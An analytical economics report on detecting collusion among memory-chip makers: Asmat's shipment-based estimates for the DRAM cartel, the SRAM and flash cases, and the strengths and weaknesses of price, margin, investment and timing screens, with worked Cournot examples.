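Prices of the three main DRAM generations moved differently. The 16Mb, 64Mb and 128Mb generations, named for the number of megabits on a chip, together brought in 93% of DRAM revenue. In the first collusive phase, the price of the oldest chip, the 16Mb, rose by up to 25% from its early-1999 level, while 64Mb and 128Mb prices fell. After the cartel ended, the 16Mb price fell and the other two rose. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have revealed the cartel in 16Mb prices but suggested that collusion lowered the prices of the newer chips.

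Testimony at the trial of a Hynix executive supports part of this pattern. The defendants' own economist, using data from a different research firm, said that prices in the last phase rose much more for the 16Mb chip than for newer ones. But Asmat studied shipments instead of prices, because with a single market price per chip, ten collusive quarters are too few to estimate the effect on prices reliably.

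### Comparing members with outsiders

The Gartner data list shipments by firm, so Asmat could compare 11 cartel members with the competitive fringe of firms that had stayed out. His method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

estimated cartel effect = change in members' output − change in outsiders' output

Each change compares the collusive quarters with other quarters. If members shipped 20% less than usual and outsiders 10% more, the estimated effect would be a fall of about 30 percentage points relative to outsiders. Subtracting the outsiders' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slump in computer sales.

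The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the cartel. Members were larger, had more experience and moved sooner to new chips. Asmat therefore adjusted for each firm's past production of the chip, its output of the next generation and worldwide PC sales. He included next-generation output because firms wind down an old chip as its successor takes over. A power cut or financial trouble could reduce output of both chips at once and hide this effect, so he isolated it using the time since a firm had started making the newer chip.

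His sample had 2,387 observations from 1997 to 2011, each covering one firm's shipments of one chip in one quarter. The main results are below, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

| Chip | Members' share of output, 1998–2002 | Number of outsiders | Members' output relative to outsiders' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16Mb | 76% | 11 | −46% | −67% to −11% |
| 64Mb | 90% | 9 | −2% | −37% to +52% |
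| 128Mb | 97% | 6 | +38% | −13% to +118% |

Cartel members' output of the 16Mb chip clearly fell relative to that of non-members. The estimates show no clear reduction for the two newer chips. This fits the theory that learning by doing makes it harder for a cartel to restrict output of new chips.

The 46% is the gap between cartel members and outsiders, so it overstates how much output buyers lost. Asmat assumed that half of the gap came from members cutting production by 23% and half from outsiders raising theirs by 23%. Members made about three-quarters of the 16Mb chips, so their cut would lower total output by 17.5% and the outsiders' increase would add back 5.5%, leaving a net fall of 12%. Allowing for statistical error, he estimated that total 16Mb output fell by between 3.1% and 24.6%.

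An economist working for the companies that had bought DRAM directly made the only other estimate in the civil cases. Using monthly data and the makers' confidential costs, the economist estimated that the cartel reduced the whole industry's output by 0.8–13.6% during the collusive periods. The two ranges overlap but measure different things, and one would expect a smaller effect across the whole industry if the cartel mainly affected the oldest chip. The makers settled before any court ruled on the estimate.

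Both estimates are well below what a perfect cartel would achieve. In the earlier example of three firms, a cartel cuts output by a third. The real cartel's members exchanged prices for years and controlled most of the market, but they probably reduced the market's output by less than a sixth.

Even so, a small cut in output can cost buyers a lot. Two studies that Asmat cites found an elasticity of DRAM demand near 1, so the direct buyers' range implies prices about 1–16% higher. AnandTech put the overcharge to American computer makers at $1 billion or more, without explaining the figure. US sales were over $5 billion a year, so $1 billion would be at most about 8% of what American buyers spent during the ten collusive quarters, which is at least plausible.

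A shortfall of this size is almost invisible in a fast-growing market. A 7% reduction, the middle of the direct buyers' range, equals about six weeks of growth at the pace of American consumption in 1995–1997. Total supply grew rapidly throughout the cartel, so an observer would have needed each firm's data, and firms outside the cartel to compare them with, to find any sign of restraint.

### Weak points in the estimates

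Asmat's results for newer chips are weak evidence of competition. The 64Mb interval runs from a relative fall of 37% to a rise of 52%, so members could have cut production substantially without the test detecting it. The 128Mb result is even weaker evidence, because six outsiders with 3% of output make a poor comparison group. The difference between the 16Mb and 128Mb estimates is statistically strong, since one this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time if there were no true difference. For the 16Mb and 64Mb estimates, that probability is nearly 8%, so the difference is only suggestive.

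The 16Mb result depends heavily on what firms outside the cartel did. According to Asmat's estimates, in the collusive quarters these outsiders shipped about twice as many 16Mb chips as the other factors in his model would predict, while members shipped about 7% more than predicted. Members therefore held back only relative to the outsiders. If demand for 16Mb chips was unusually strong, members passed up sales they would otherwise have made, but if the outsiders grew because they had few newer chips to sell, members may not have restricted output at all.

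Asmat's even split of the 46% matters for the same reason. By the same simple arithmetic, total 16Mb output would have risen by about 1% if members accounted for only 10 of the 46 points and outsiders for 36, but fallen by 35% if members accounted for all 46. The published range of 3.1–24.6% includes statistical uncertainty but not the uncertainty about this split.

Some of the difference may also have started before the cartel, since Korean and Japanese firms were already cutting back on 16Mb chips in 1997. Asmat tested for such a trend and found no significant difference between future cartel members and other firms in 1997 and 1998. But those estimates are as imprecise as the main ones, and he could not run the test for the 128Mb chip. The test period also overlaps with the cartel, which by the European Commission's dates was already operating in the second half of 1998.

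His treatment of the price war adds two opposing errors. If members were trying to ruin Hynix, they may have produced more than independent firms would have, which makes the collusive periods look more restrictive than they were. If their continuing talks held back some output, the collusive periods look less restrictive than they were.

### Did members cheat on the newest chip?

If members did not cut output of the newest chip, they may have been trying to stop outsiders from gaining a foothold rather than cheating. Or senior executives may not have had enough data to agree on volumes. Asmat looked for direct signs of cheating in how the firms ranked by size. In a normal DRAM generation, the first firms to start production usually remain the largest for several years, but a member that secretly expanded could overtake those ahead of it.

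He measured the correlation between each firm's order of entry and its output rank during a chip's first four years. A correlation of 1 would mean the order never changed. The correlation was 0.43 for the 128Mb chip, against 0.65–0.83 for the other five chips he plotted. The drop remained statistically significant when he compared the 128Mb chip only with generations close to it in time. The 64Mb chip showed no similar drop, although members do not seem to have restricted its output either.

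The low correlation shows that the firms' rankings changed, but not why. In the early years of the 128Mb chip, Hynix's rivals openly tried to take its customers in a price war. Elpida took over DRAM sales from NEC and Hitachi in March 2001, and Toshiba sold its American DRAM business to Micron in April 2002. Any of these events could have changed the rankings without secret cheating. The test would be more convincing if the trial records showed that the firms that moved up had broken an agreement.

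Asmat's results still help an analyst decide where to look for a cartel's effect. It is most likely to appear in an old chip that engineers are no longer learning to make more efficiently, and each firm's shipments can reveal an effect that industry totals hide. To separate a cartel's cuts from the normal decline of an old chip, the analyst also needs to compare its members with firms outside the cartel that sell the same chip and face the same change in demand.

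### The SRAM and NAND flash cases

The Justice Department opened two more investigations of memory makers while the DRAM cases were still under way, one into SRAM in 2006 and one into NAND flash in 2007. It closed both without charging anyone.

Buyers of SRAM and flash memory brought civil suits. The SRAM makers settled. In the flash case, a federal judge refused in 2010 to let indirect buyers, such as people who bought flash memory inside other products, sue as a single class, and the litigation ended without a finding of collusion.

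Asmat lists cartels in three types of memory chip, presumably these two and DRAM, among those discovered in high-technology industries, but only the DRAM investigation led to convictions. Companies may settle because they are guilty or because a trial would be expensive and risky, so the SRAM payments do not prove that there was a cartel. The DRAM case is therefore the only one researchers can use to test a method on memory makers known to have colluded.

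## Testing prices for signs of coordination

Prices are the easiest market data to obtain, so a search for coordination often starts with them. A screen is a statistical test that flags suspicious behaviour without proving its cause. Screens have had some success. *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies* (Harrington, 2021) describes how two professors found collusion on the Nasdaq stock exchange by accident, when they noticed that dealers were avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. But *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) reports that a US Justice Department unit spent six years in the 1970s looking for identical bids in government auctions without finding a single conspiracy.

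### How prices respond to cost and demand

The four explanations for short supply imply different price responses to cost and demand. The Cournot example with three firms can be restated with demand as price = A − output and a cost of c per unit. Independent firms then charge (A + 3c) ÷ 4, and a perfect cartel charges (A + c) ÷ 2. If the factories are full, the price is A minus their combined capacity, regardless of unit cost.

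| Explanation | Price change if A rises by 1 | Price change if c rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 1 | 0 |
| Independent restraint | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Tacit coordination, if complete | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement, if complete | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are identical because the firms maximise the same combined profit whether or not they have talked. Partial coordination gives figures between those for independent firms and those for a cartel.

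### Unusually steady prices

The variance test checks whether prices move less than expected under competition. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average, and requires only a series of prices.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues developed the test from the case of suppliers who rigged bids for frozen perch sold to the US military in Philadelphia. The conspiracy collapsed in 1988 after reports of an investigation.

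| Weekly price of frozen perch | During the conspiracy | After its collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Average, per pound | $3.54 | $2.97 |
| Standard deviation | $0.078 | $0.283 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.022 | 0.095 |

The average price fell by 16%, while its standard deviation rose by 263%. The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52%. A cartel may keep its price steady because each change requires another round of coordination. It may also pass on only part of a change in cost to avoid making customers suspicious.

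Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the test to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They looked for neighbouring stations with high, steady prices and found none. The highest coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times the lowest, compared with a more than fourfold difference in the perch case. They could not tell whether the stations were competing or the test had missed collusion, and they doubted that screening was a good use of an authority's resources.

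Evidence from other cartels on whether collusion steadies prices is mixed. According to the review in Crede's *A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion* (2015), prices were steadier under two Italian cartels, in motor fuel and pharmacy products, but the results for the citric acid and lysine cartels were unclear. The working paper *The influence of collusion on price changes* compared ten major cartels and found that no single descriptive statistic, including the variance, was a robust test. Crede reports that the published version, which covered 11 cartels, found the variance to be the only robust one. The finding is not very secure, because it changed when the sample gained one cartel.

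In memory chips, the test may even give the wrong result. If the unit cost in the Cournot example alternates between 16 and 24, the coefficient of variation of the price is 0.075 for independent firms and 0.033 for a cartel, so the cartel's price is steadier, as in the perch case. If demand, A, alternates between 90 and 110 instead, the coefficient is 0.063 for independent firms and 0.083 for the cartel, so the cartel's price is less steady. The second case matters because sudden changes in demand cause much of the movement in memory prices. Prices move even more when factories are full, because output cannot rise to meet extra demand. Coordination can also cause large price swings, as it did when the DRAM cartel turned on Hynix in 2001.

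The downward trend in memory prices also distorts measures of price variation. A quarterly price that falls from $10 to $4 in six equal steps has a coefficient of variation of 0.29, while one that falls to $7 in six equal steps has a coefficient of 0.12. Both prices are perfectly predictable, and a slowdown in cost reductions alone could explain the difference. An analyst should therefore measure variation around the trend. Even then, contract prices may be steady because buyers negotiated ceilings, so low variance in memory prices is weak evidence of any kind of coordination.

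### A change in how prices are set

When a cartel starts or ends, the relationship between price, cost and demand should change abruptly, which economists call a structural break. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, recommends looking for breaks at the dates of events that could have started or ended a cartel, such as the founding of a trade association or the opening of an investigation. The date should come from outside the price data, because an analyst who picks the date at which a chart turns upward and then runs an ordinary test for a break there is likely to find one by chance.

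Crede's method does not need a date. It estimates an equation of this form:

change in price = a × change in costs + b × change in demand + c × change in market structure + error

The analyst re-estimates the equation on a moving window of data and checks whether the coefficients or errors shift more than would be expected by chance.

Crede tried this on monthly pasta prices from 2003 to 2012 in Italy, Spain and France. Italian makers ran a cartel from October 2006 to March 2008, and Spanish makers ran one for about three months in 2007. France had no cartel, but the price of durum wheat jumped and French pasta prices rose by about 30%. The tests found breaks in Italy and Spain. In France, seven of the nine versions found none, because rising costs explained the price increase. When Crede left out the cost and demand variables, the moving-window tests wrongly flagged France too.

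Crede used the method to date the first Italian break to June 2007, eight months after the cartel began and nine months before the competition authority learned of it. But the estimate used data up to 2012, so the authority could not have made it at the time. Crede also found breaks after the cartels had ended and attributed them to tacit collusion, which the method cannot distinguish from explicit collusion.

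Memory makers' costs are much harder to observe than the price of wheat. They depend on yields, which the makers largely keep secret, and on experience gained in production. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, lists technology shifts and market exits among the innocent changes that can distort a screen's results, and memory has had many of both. When Micron bought Elpida in 2013, the number of large DRAM makers fell from four to three. In the Cournot example, the same change raises the price from 36 to 40 without any coordination.

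Full factories cause a much larger break. Once the firms in the example reach capacity, an increase in demand raises the price four times as much as before, and changes in cost no longer affect it. A break caused by a physical limit should appear when factories fill up and disappear when new ones open. Independent restraint should cause a break only if something else changes, such as the number of makers or the technology. Tacit coordination or an agreement can cause a break while factories still have spare capacity. A break caused by an agreement should follow contact between rivals, but an analyst cannot see that contact in price data.

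A break can also mark the end of tacit coordination. Harrington notes that abnormally low prices preceded the cartels in graphite electrodes and citric acid, perhaps because a shock had ended tacit coordination and the firms then turned to explicit collusion. The collapse of DRAM prices before 1998 fits that pattern, but excess capacity at the time is enough to explain it.

Some tests look for repeated switches between two ways of setting prices. Porter applied one to the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that operated openly in the 1880s, before the Sherman Act. He found between six and eleven switches, and freight rates fell by about 40% when a price war began, without a matching change in cost or demand. This approach doesn't require a period known to be free of collusion for comparison. However, Porter could easily observe whether the Great Lakes were open to ships,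 which was a major influence on demand. Memory chips have no such simple indicator, and if the analyst measures demand badly, an ordinary boom and bust can look like a cartel followed by a price war.

### Predicting the price without a cartel

Lawyers call the price that buyers would have paid without a cartel the "but-for" price. Estimating it is the usual way to calculate damages. Cornerstone Research's *Surfacing Hidden Assumptions In Sample Prediction Method* (2025) still describes a comparison with "clean" prices as typical. Clean prices come from before or after the alleged conspiracy, or from a similar market without one.

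Nieberding (2006), in *Estimating Overcharges in Antitrust Cases Using a Reduced-Form Approach*, explains two versions. One uses all the data:

price = b₀ + b₁ × cost + b₂ × demand + b₃ × competing supply + g × cartel

Here "cartel" equals 1 in the suspect period and 0 otherwise, so g is the average overcharge. The other version estimates the equation without its last term, using only clean periods, then predicts prices in the suspect period. The overcharge is the actual price minus the predicted price. Both versions need a long series of prices, costs and demand, and both assume price responds to cost and demand the same way in every period.

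That assumption fails when factories reach full capacity. In the Cournot example, an analyst with clean data from years of spare capacity would estimate price = 0.25 × A + 0.75 × c. Suppose A then rises from 100 to 200 while capacity stays at 60 and cost at 20. The equation predicts 65, but the actual price is 140. The analyst would report an overcharge of 115% even though the firms were acting independently and producing all they could.

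Adding capacity to the equation would remove this error but could introduce another. If the makers had jointly decided some years earlier not to build factories, the lack of capacity would itself result from coordination, and a regression that took capacity as given would show no overcharge. The analyst has to use the investment benchmark to decide separately whether capacity was lower than independent firms would have built.

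Finding clean years is just as difficult. The only undisputed years with three large makers are 2013–2015, and Lee thought the makers were cooperating even then. Suppose the makers would charge 40 if they acted independently, charged 50 in the "clean" years through tacit coordination, and later agreed to charge 60. The regression would put the overcharge at 20% instead of 50%. If tacit coordination had already raised the price to 60, an agreement that kept it there would produce no measured overcharge.

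Errors in dating have a similar effect. *Cartel Dating* shows that misdating the period of collusion tends to make the but-for price too high and the overcharge too low. For instance, if the competitive price is $10, the cartel price is $12, and two of the eight quarters used as a competitive benchmark were collusive, the benchmark average is $10.50. The overcharge appears to be 14% instead of 20%. Including years of unusually fierce competition in the benchmark, such as the "chicken game" of 2007–2008, causes the opposite error.

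The choice of baseline years became an issue when the computer company Oracle sued Micron in 2010 over the DRAM cartel. Micron's economists argued that 1998–2002 had coincided with a technology boom and used a longer period that covered several complete industry cycles, according to *Oracle America Inc v Micron Technology Inc* by CRA, the consultancy Micron had hired. The case settled within days of CRA's reports, so no court decided which years were the better baseline.

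Regressions worked better in two other electronics cartel cases, perhaps because investigators had already found the agreements. In the cathode-ray tube case, the plaintiffs' economist estimated overcharges of about 10.7% on computer monitor tubes and 6.1% on television tubes, according to Econ One's *In re Cathode Ray Tube (CRT) Antitrust Litigation*. The equation included the previous period's price because cartel members had based their targets on it. An expert report on LCD panels bought by Dell, published by the US Department of Justice, calculates no overcharge for 2005 and 2006 because the model fitted those years badly. The expert thought the cartel had weakened after Samsung told senior employees to stop fixing prices. An analyst without the internal documents would have seen the poor fit but not this possible explanation for it.

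The size and timing of the gap can still distinguish some of the explanations. A physical limit should produce a gap that closes as new factories open. Independent restraint should produce no gap if the clean years are comparable. Tacit coordination and an agreement should both produce a gap that lasts even after the makers have had time to build new factories, but only if the clean years were competitive.

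### Margins above the benchmark

A margin test compares the makers' margin with the one expected from independent firms:

price-cost margin = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit. The analyst needs that cost, the elasticity of demand and each firm's market share.

High margins are common in industries without cartels because of patents, differences between products or customers' difficulty comparing prices. Harrington therefore considers a high margin a poor sign of collusion but a sharp increase in margin a better one, because only a large change in cost or demand would otherwise explain the increase, and such a change should be easy to see.

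The AI boom is a large, visible change in demand. In the Cournot example, when A is 200 and the cost is 20, the margins are as follows.

| Situation | Price | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Independent firms, after expanding | 65 | 69% |
| Perfect cartel, tacit or agreed, after expanding | 110 | 82% |
| Factories full at the old capacity of 60 | 140 | 86% |

Margins are highest when physical capacity limits output, so an extremely high margin is not a sign of coordination when factories are full. An 80% margin with many machines idle would be much more suspicious. It would show that the makers were holding back more output than the benchmark predicts, but not whether they had agreed to do so.

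Learning by doing makes marginal cost hard to measure. If a chip costs $10 to make but production experience from it saves the firm $2 on later chips, its effective cost is $8. At a price of $9, the accounting margin is −11%, but the margin that matters for the firm's decision is +11%. *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction*, a study of five DRAM generations, found that makers consider how their current output will affect rivals' later output, and that price-cost margins are likely overestimated. The same prices can therefore pass or fail a margin test, depending on the cost model.

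### How much cartels usually overcharge

Past cartels give an idea of how large an effect the tests have to detect. *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor, 2004) collected 674 overcharge estimates from published studies. The median was 25% overall, 18% for domestic cartels and 32% for international ones. The mean was 49%, because a few estimates were extremely high. Peak overcharges were typically twice a cartel's long-run average.

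Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, re-examined a later version of Connor's data with 1,119 cartel episodes. The raw overcharge estimates had a mean of 45.5% and a median of 23%, and ranged from zero to 1,800%. About a third of the episodes had no formal proof or admission of guilt. Many estimates also came from simply comparing prices at different times, a method that counts every price change as an effect of the cartel. After correcting for such biases, they obtained a mean of 15.5% and a median of 16.0%. They also warned against calculating overcharges from margins as if competitive firms earned nothing above cost. In the original Cournot example, a cartel price of 60 is 200% above cost but only 50% above what independent firms would charge.

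The corrected figures are probably the better guide to a typical cartel, though they depend on a statistical model of the errors in other people's work. Both sets of figures are small compared with the changes in memory prices. Suppose the price of a chip rises from $2 to $10. Without a cartel, the price would have reached $8.62 if the overcharge was 16%, or $8 if it was 25%. Only a 400% overcharge would explain the whole increase, and only about 1% of the estimates in Connor's data are higher than that.

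A several-fold price increase therefore suggests that the main cause was a change in demand or a shortage of capacity, although a cartel may have added to it. To detect an overcharge of 16%, an analyst would have to predict the price without a cartel with an error of less than 16%. Few forecasters of memory prices have been that accurate even in calmer years, and the analyst would be making this prediction after demand had moved further than at any time in the data from cartel-free periods.

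### How much a positive test proves

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms if agreements are rare. Suppose 5% of suspect periods involve an agreement, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 periods, the test flags 40 of the 50 that involve an agreement and 190 of the other 950. The chance that a flagged period involves an agreement is therefore 40 ÷ 230, or about 17%.

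A second test of equal accuracy helps a lot if its errors have nothing to do with those of the first.

| Evidence | Flagged, with agreement | Flagged, without agreement | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Two tests, independent errors | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Two tests, partly shared errors | 32 | 114 | 22% |
| Two tests, identical errors | 40 | 190 | 17% |

In the third row, the second test repeats 60% of the first test's false alarms. Price tests for memory are likely to share errors in this way because they use the same prices and often the same estimate of demand. If the analyst underestimates how much memory AI servers need, the structural-break test, the but-for regression and the margin test can all be wrong at once. Tests that use other data, such as Asmat's comparison of shipments by cartel members and outsiders, add more evidence than another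 price test would.

Tacit coordination is another source of shared error. Suppose that 100 of the 950 periods without an agreement involve tacit coordination, and that each test flags 80% of these too. The other 110 false alarms come from the remaining 850 periods. If two tests are otherwise independent, about 110 periods will be flagged by both, of which 32 involve an agreement and 64 involve tacit coordination. A period flagged by both tests therefore has an 87% chance of involving some kind of coordination, but only a 29% chance of involving an agreement. More tests of the same kind cannot raise the chance of an agreement above a third, because there are twice as many tacit cases as agreements and the tests flag both at the same rate.

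The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If agreements were present in 20% of suspect periods, a single positive test would imply a 50% chance of an agreement. If they were present in 1%, the chance would be 4%. Harrington thinks collusion is rare in most economies, so even most markets with ideal conditions for it probably don't have it. The old convictions are a reason to start with a higher figure for DRAM, but nobody knows how much higher.

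### Machine learning and bid rigging

Newer screens use machine learning to tell collusive prices from competitive ones. Researchers have built most of them to detect bid rigging, where companies decide in advance who will win a contract and the others submit higher bids for show. For each contract in a set of past cases, the researcher calculates statistics such as the variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of the bids, and an algorithm learns which combinations were common when firms were colluding. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) applies this approach to power companies' price offers. It describes a refinement that repeats the calculations for every group of three or four offers, which helps to find cartels that include only some of the bidders.

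A careful cartel can escape detection by at least the older tests. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, studied road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino who rigged almost every contract from 1999 to 2005. The firms met weekly under a written agreement and gave priority to those that were close to the site and had little other work. Those firms probably had the lowest costs, so the bids followed costs much as competitive bids would, and standard tests often failed to detect the collusion. Imhof and colleagues estimated an overcharge of at least 45%. The lowest bids were close to or above the public engineers' cost estimates during the cartel, and about 30% below them after it collapsed. The engineers had evidently based their estimates on cartel prices, which made the estimates an unreliable benchmark, just as prices from a supposedly clean year are unreliable if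 firms were tacitly coordinating then.

These methods do not carry over to published memory prices. The Ticino study had 1,289 individual bids for 223 contracts and a known date on which the collusion ended. DRAM researchers usually have one average price per chip, and only one proven cartel on which to train an algorithm. An algorithm trained on road contracts would not account for learning by doing or for factories that take three years to build.

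A large memory buyer has better data, because it knows what each maker quoted. But a phone maker that negotiates with three suppliers each quarter collects only 12 quotes a year for each product. With so few quotes, it may do better to look for specific oddities, as in the Nasdaq case. One example is a supplier that regularly quotes high prices to a customer it previously tried to win.

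## Testing output, investment and public statements

Factory and investment data are more direct evidence than prices of whether makers hold back supply. The table lists five tests that use these data and the results to expect during a boom under each explanation.

| Test | Physical limit | Independent restraint | Tacit coordination | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are factories full? | Yes | Usually, though a large maker may idle some lines | Several makers may leave lines idle | As under tacit coordination, perhaps with cuts in agreed proportions |
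| What delays expansion? | Clean rooms, machines or staff | The maker's own decision not to order | Expectations about rivals | Commitments to rivals |
| Does investment respond to price? | Orders rise at once, output later | In line with the benchmark | Less than the benchmark | Less than the benchmark |
| Does the fringe expand? | Only if it has room the large makers lack | Yes, faster than the large makers | Yes, unless it joins in | Yes, unless it joins in |
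| Who moves first? | Moves follow delivery and building dates | Each maker follows its own news and market news | One moves, and the rest follow after seeing it | Makers may move together, after contact |

### Are the factories full?

A factory's utilization is the number of wafers it starts divided by the number it could start. The second number is hard to establish. Suppose a factory has room for 100,000 wafers a month and starts 80,000. If engineers have stopped lines for 12,000 wafers to convert them to a new generation, and lines for another 5,000 are waiting for a machine, the factory could start only 3,000 more. An outsider would put idle capacity at 20%, but only 3% is usable.

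Quarterly accounts can help test a manufacturer's claim that its factories are full. Under American and international accounting rules, a manufacturer that runs well below normal capacity has to expense the fixed costs of its idle plant immediately, instead of adding them to the value of its inventory. A large charge of this kind during a shortage would contradict the claim. The absence of a charge is weaker evidence that the factories are full, because managers have some freedom to decide what "normal" means.

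Zimmerman (2015) reports that a DRAM maker needs about a quarter to expand its production lines and another quarter to produce the chips. Low output early in a boom may therefore reflect a poor forecast made six months before. A poor forecast is a less plausible explanation when usable lines stay idle through a year of rising prices. Idle lines also rule out a physical limit on output, but a large maker could still be idling them for its own benefit, without colluding.

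### What is delaying expansion?

To make more wafers, a chipmaker needs clean-room space, machines and trained staff, and whichever is scarcest limits how many it can add. If it has clean-room space for 20,000 more wafers a month, machines for 12,000 and staff for 15,000, it can add 12,000. Building more clean-room space would not raise output until it also had more machines.

When a chip maker blames a shortage for limiting its output, the analyst should check whether it is trying to relieve that shortage. A maker short of machines should have large orders outstanding, and its suppliers should have long backlogs. A maker short of clean rooms should be building quickly and filling each room as it opens. An empty clean room suggests restraint if suppliers could deliver machines within a few months, but not if they all have a year's backlog.

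Makers also compete for the same machines and contractors, so a large order from one can delay another's expansion. A physical limit would then explain why the second maker is expanding slowly while its rival expands quickly.

### Does investment respond to price as it did before?

An analyst can estimate how strongly investment responded to prices in earlier booms:

change in investment = a + b × earlier change in price + c × change in expected demand + error

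If b is lower in the latest boom, makers are investing less than they used to at the same prices. Part of any decline in b should come from consolidation. In the earlier Cournot example, suppose demand rises from price = 100 − output to price = 200 − output.

| Makers | Capacity before | Capacity after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven independent firms | 73 | 165 | 92 |
| Three independent firms | 60 | 135 | 75 |
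| Three firms in a perfect cartel | 40 | 90 | 50 |

Three independent firms add 18% less capacity than eleven, and a cartel adds 45% less. If the capacity response to a boom is 20% weaker than in the 1990s, having fewer firms could explain it, but a response 40% weaker would need another explanation. With only a handful of booms to compare, the analyst may be unable to tell 20% from 40%. The comparison also has to allow for the value of waiting to invest when demand is uncertain.

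Investment as a share of revenue is a popular shortcut, but it falls automatically when prices jump. A maker with $40 billion of revenue and $14 billion of investment spends 35%. If prices quadruple and the maker doubles its investment, the share falls to 17.5%, which looks like restraint. Looking only at dollars can overstate expansion. If the cost of adding a wafer of capacity has risen by half, doubling investment buys only a third more new capacity than before.

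### Does holding back pay a firm on its own?

When a maker sells one more bit, it receives the price of that bit but lowers the price of all the others it sells. For a firm that takes its rivals' output as given,

revenue from one more bit = price × (1 − market share ÷ elasticity)

Suppose buyers take 100 units at $10 each, and one firm supplies a third of them. If the elasticity of demand is 1, selling one more unit lowers the price by 1%, or 10 cents. The firm loses $3.33 on its existing sales, so the extra unit brings in $6.67, or 67% of the price. If the unit costs $3 to make, the firm gives up $3.67 of profit by holding it back.

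With an elasticity of 0.3, the price falls by 33 cents and the firm loses $11.11 on its existing sales. The extra unit therefore reduces the firm's revenue by $1.11, before counting the cost of making it. At this elasticity, the firm earns more by holding back output, whatever its rivals do.

The table applies the formula to DRAM revenue shares from the third quarter of 2026. Each figure is the revenue from one more bit, as a percentage of the price.

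| Seller | Share | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | −26% | 62% | 79% |
| SK hynix | 28.7% | 4% | 71% | 84% |
| Micron | 20.6% | 31% | 79% | 89% |
| CXMT | 9% | 70% | 91% | 95% |
| Big three acting as one | 87.1% | −190% | 13% | 52% |

Suppose producing an extra bit costs 30% of its price. If the elasticity of demand is 0.3, Samsung and SK hynix each gain by holding back output on their own, and Micron roughly breaks even. At an elasticity of 1, no firm gains by holding back alone, but all three gain if they do it together, so restraint in this case should make an analyst suspect coordination. At 1.8, even a perfect cartel would want to sell more, so a failure to expand would suggest a physical limit or doubts about whether the price will last.

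As with the investment benchmark, the right elasticity depends on how long buyers have to adjust. If a maker idles a line for one quarter, 0.3 may be realistic, but if it decides not to build a factory, 1 or more is a better guess. The same firm may therefore gain from idling a line but lose from cancelling a factory, even if its rivals don't cut output. An analyst who applies the long-run figure to the idled line will overestimate the evidence for collusion.

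The comparison must also use the right cost, which is the running cost for an existing line and the full cost for a new factory. A full cost of 30% of a boom price becomes 60% of the new price if the price halves before the factory opens. Samsung's added revenue, 62% of the price at an elasticity of 1, would then barely cover the cost, so the company would forgo almost no profit by not building.

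Competitors can also undo the benefit of holding back output. If they replace half of the bits that a firm withholds, the price rises only half as much, which has the same effect as doubling the elasticity. For the firm with a third of the market and an elasticity of 0.3, the revenue from an extra bit goes from −11% to 44% of the price. If making that bit costs 30% of the price, it is no longer profitable for the firm to hold back alone. A claim of independent restraint is therefore more believable when rivals are already running at full capacity.

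### Does the fringe expand while the large makers hold back?

At an elasticity of 0.3, an extra bit earns CXMT 70% of its price but loses Samsung money. A small maker should therefore expand faster than a large one even without coordination. CXMT's growth is evidence against a machine shortage that affects all makers equally, but it does not show why the large makers held back.

Brazilian airlines show the pattern clearly. *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications* (Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu, 2026) examines what the two largest, GOL and LATAM, told investors between 2012 and 2016. Both cut domestic capacity, and GOL put its own reduction at about 14% over four years. GOL repeatedly complained about two smaller airlines, Avianca and Azul, and predicted that they would also cut capacity, but they never did.

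In that case the researchers had statements as well as capacity figures. GOL and LATAM each said the industry needed to cut capacity and promised to cut further. Azevedo and colleagues considered this compelling evidence of an agreement, but left open whether the airlines would have cut as much without it. The capacity figures alone would also fit two large firms responding independently to weak demand.

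CXMT is an awkward comparison for the big three because the state has invested in it and export controls restrict the machines it can buy. Taiwanese makers are a better comparison for older chips, but they are too small to show what a large maker could have built.

### Who moved first, and how fast did the others follow?

Rivals that act within days of each other have not necessarily agreed on a plan. In a 2018 price-fixing case, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, pointed out that a firm that gains by copying a price increase has no reason to wait. It also thought that frequent changes in which firm led suggested independent decisions.

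The timing of production cuts is particularly hard to interpret in memory. A collapse in prices reaches all three makers at once, so they may cut production in the same month without watching each other. Micron's fiscal quarters also end about a month before those of the Korean makers, so it may appear to lead simply because it reports first. Changes in a maker's equipment orders are a better guide than its announcement to when it decided to cut.

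How easily the first firm to cut output can reverse the cut is more informative than how quickly the others follow. If its rivals do not follow, the firm loses customers. It can reverse the cut if it has only switched off machines, but not if it has sold its factory. Lawyers call a cut that cannot be reversed "perilous leading", and courts treat it as a sign that the firm knew others would follow.

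In the three-firm example, the effect of an output cut on a firm's profit depends heavily on what its rivals do. Suppose one firm cuts from 20 units to 13.3, its one-third share of the cartel's output. If its rivals do the same, its quarterly profit rises from 400 to 533. If they instead expand to 22.2 units each, its profit falls to 296.

| | Cut it can reverse after a quarter | Cut that lasts three years |
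|---|---|---|
| Gain over three years if rivals follow | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Loss if rivals expand | 104 | 1,244 |
| Chance of being followed needed to break even | 6% | 44% |

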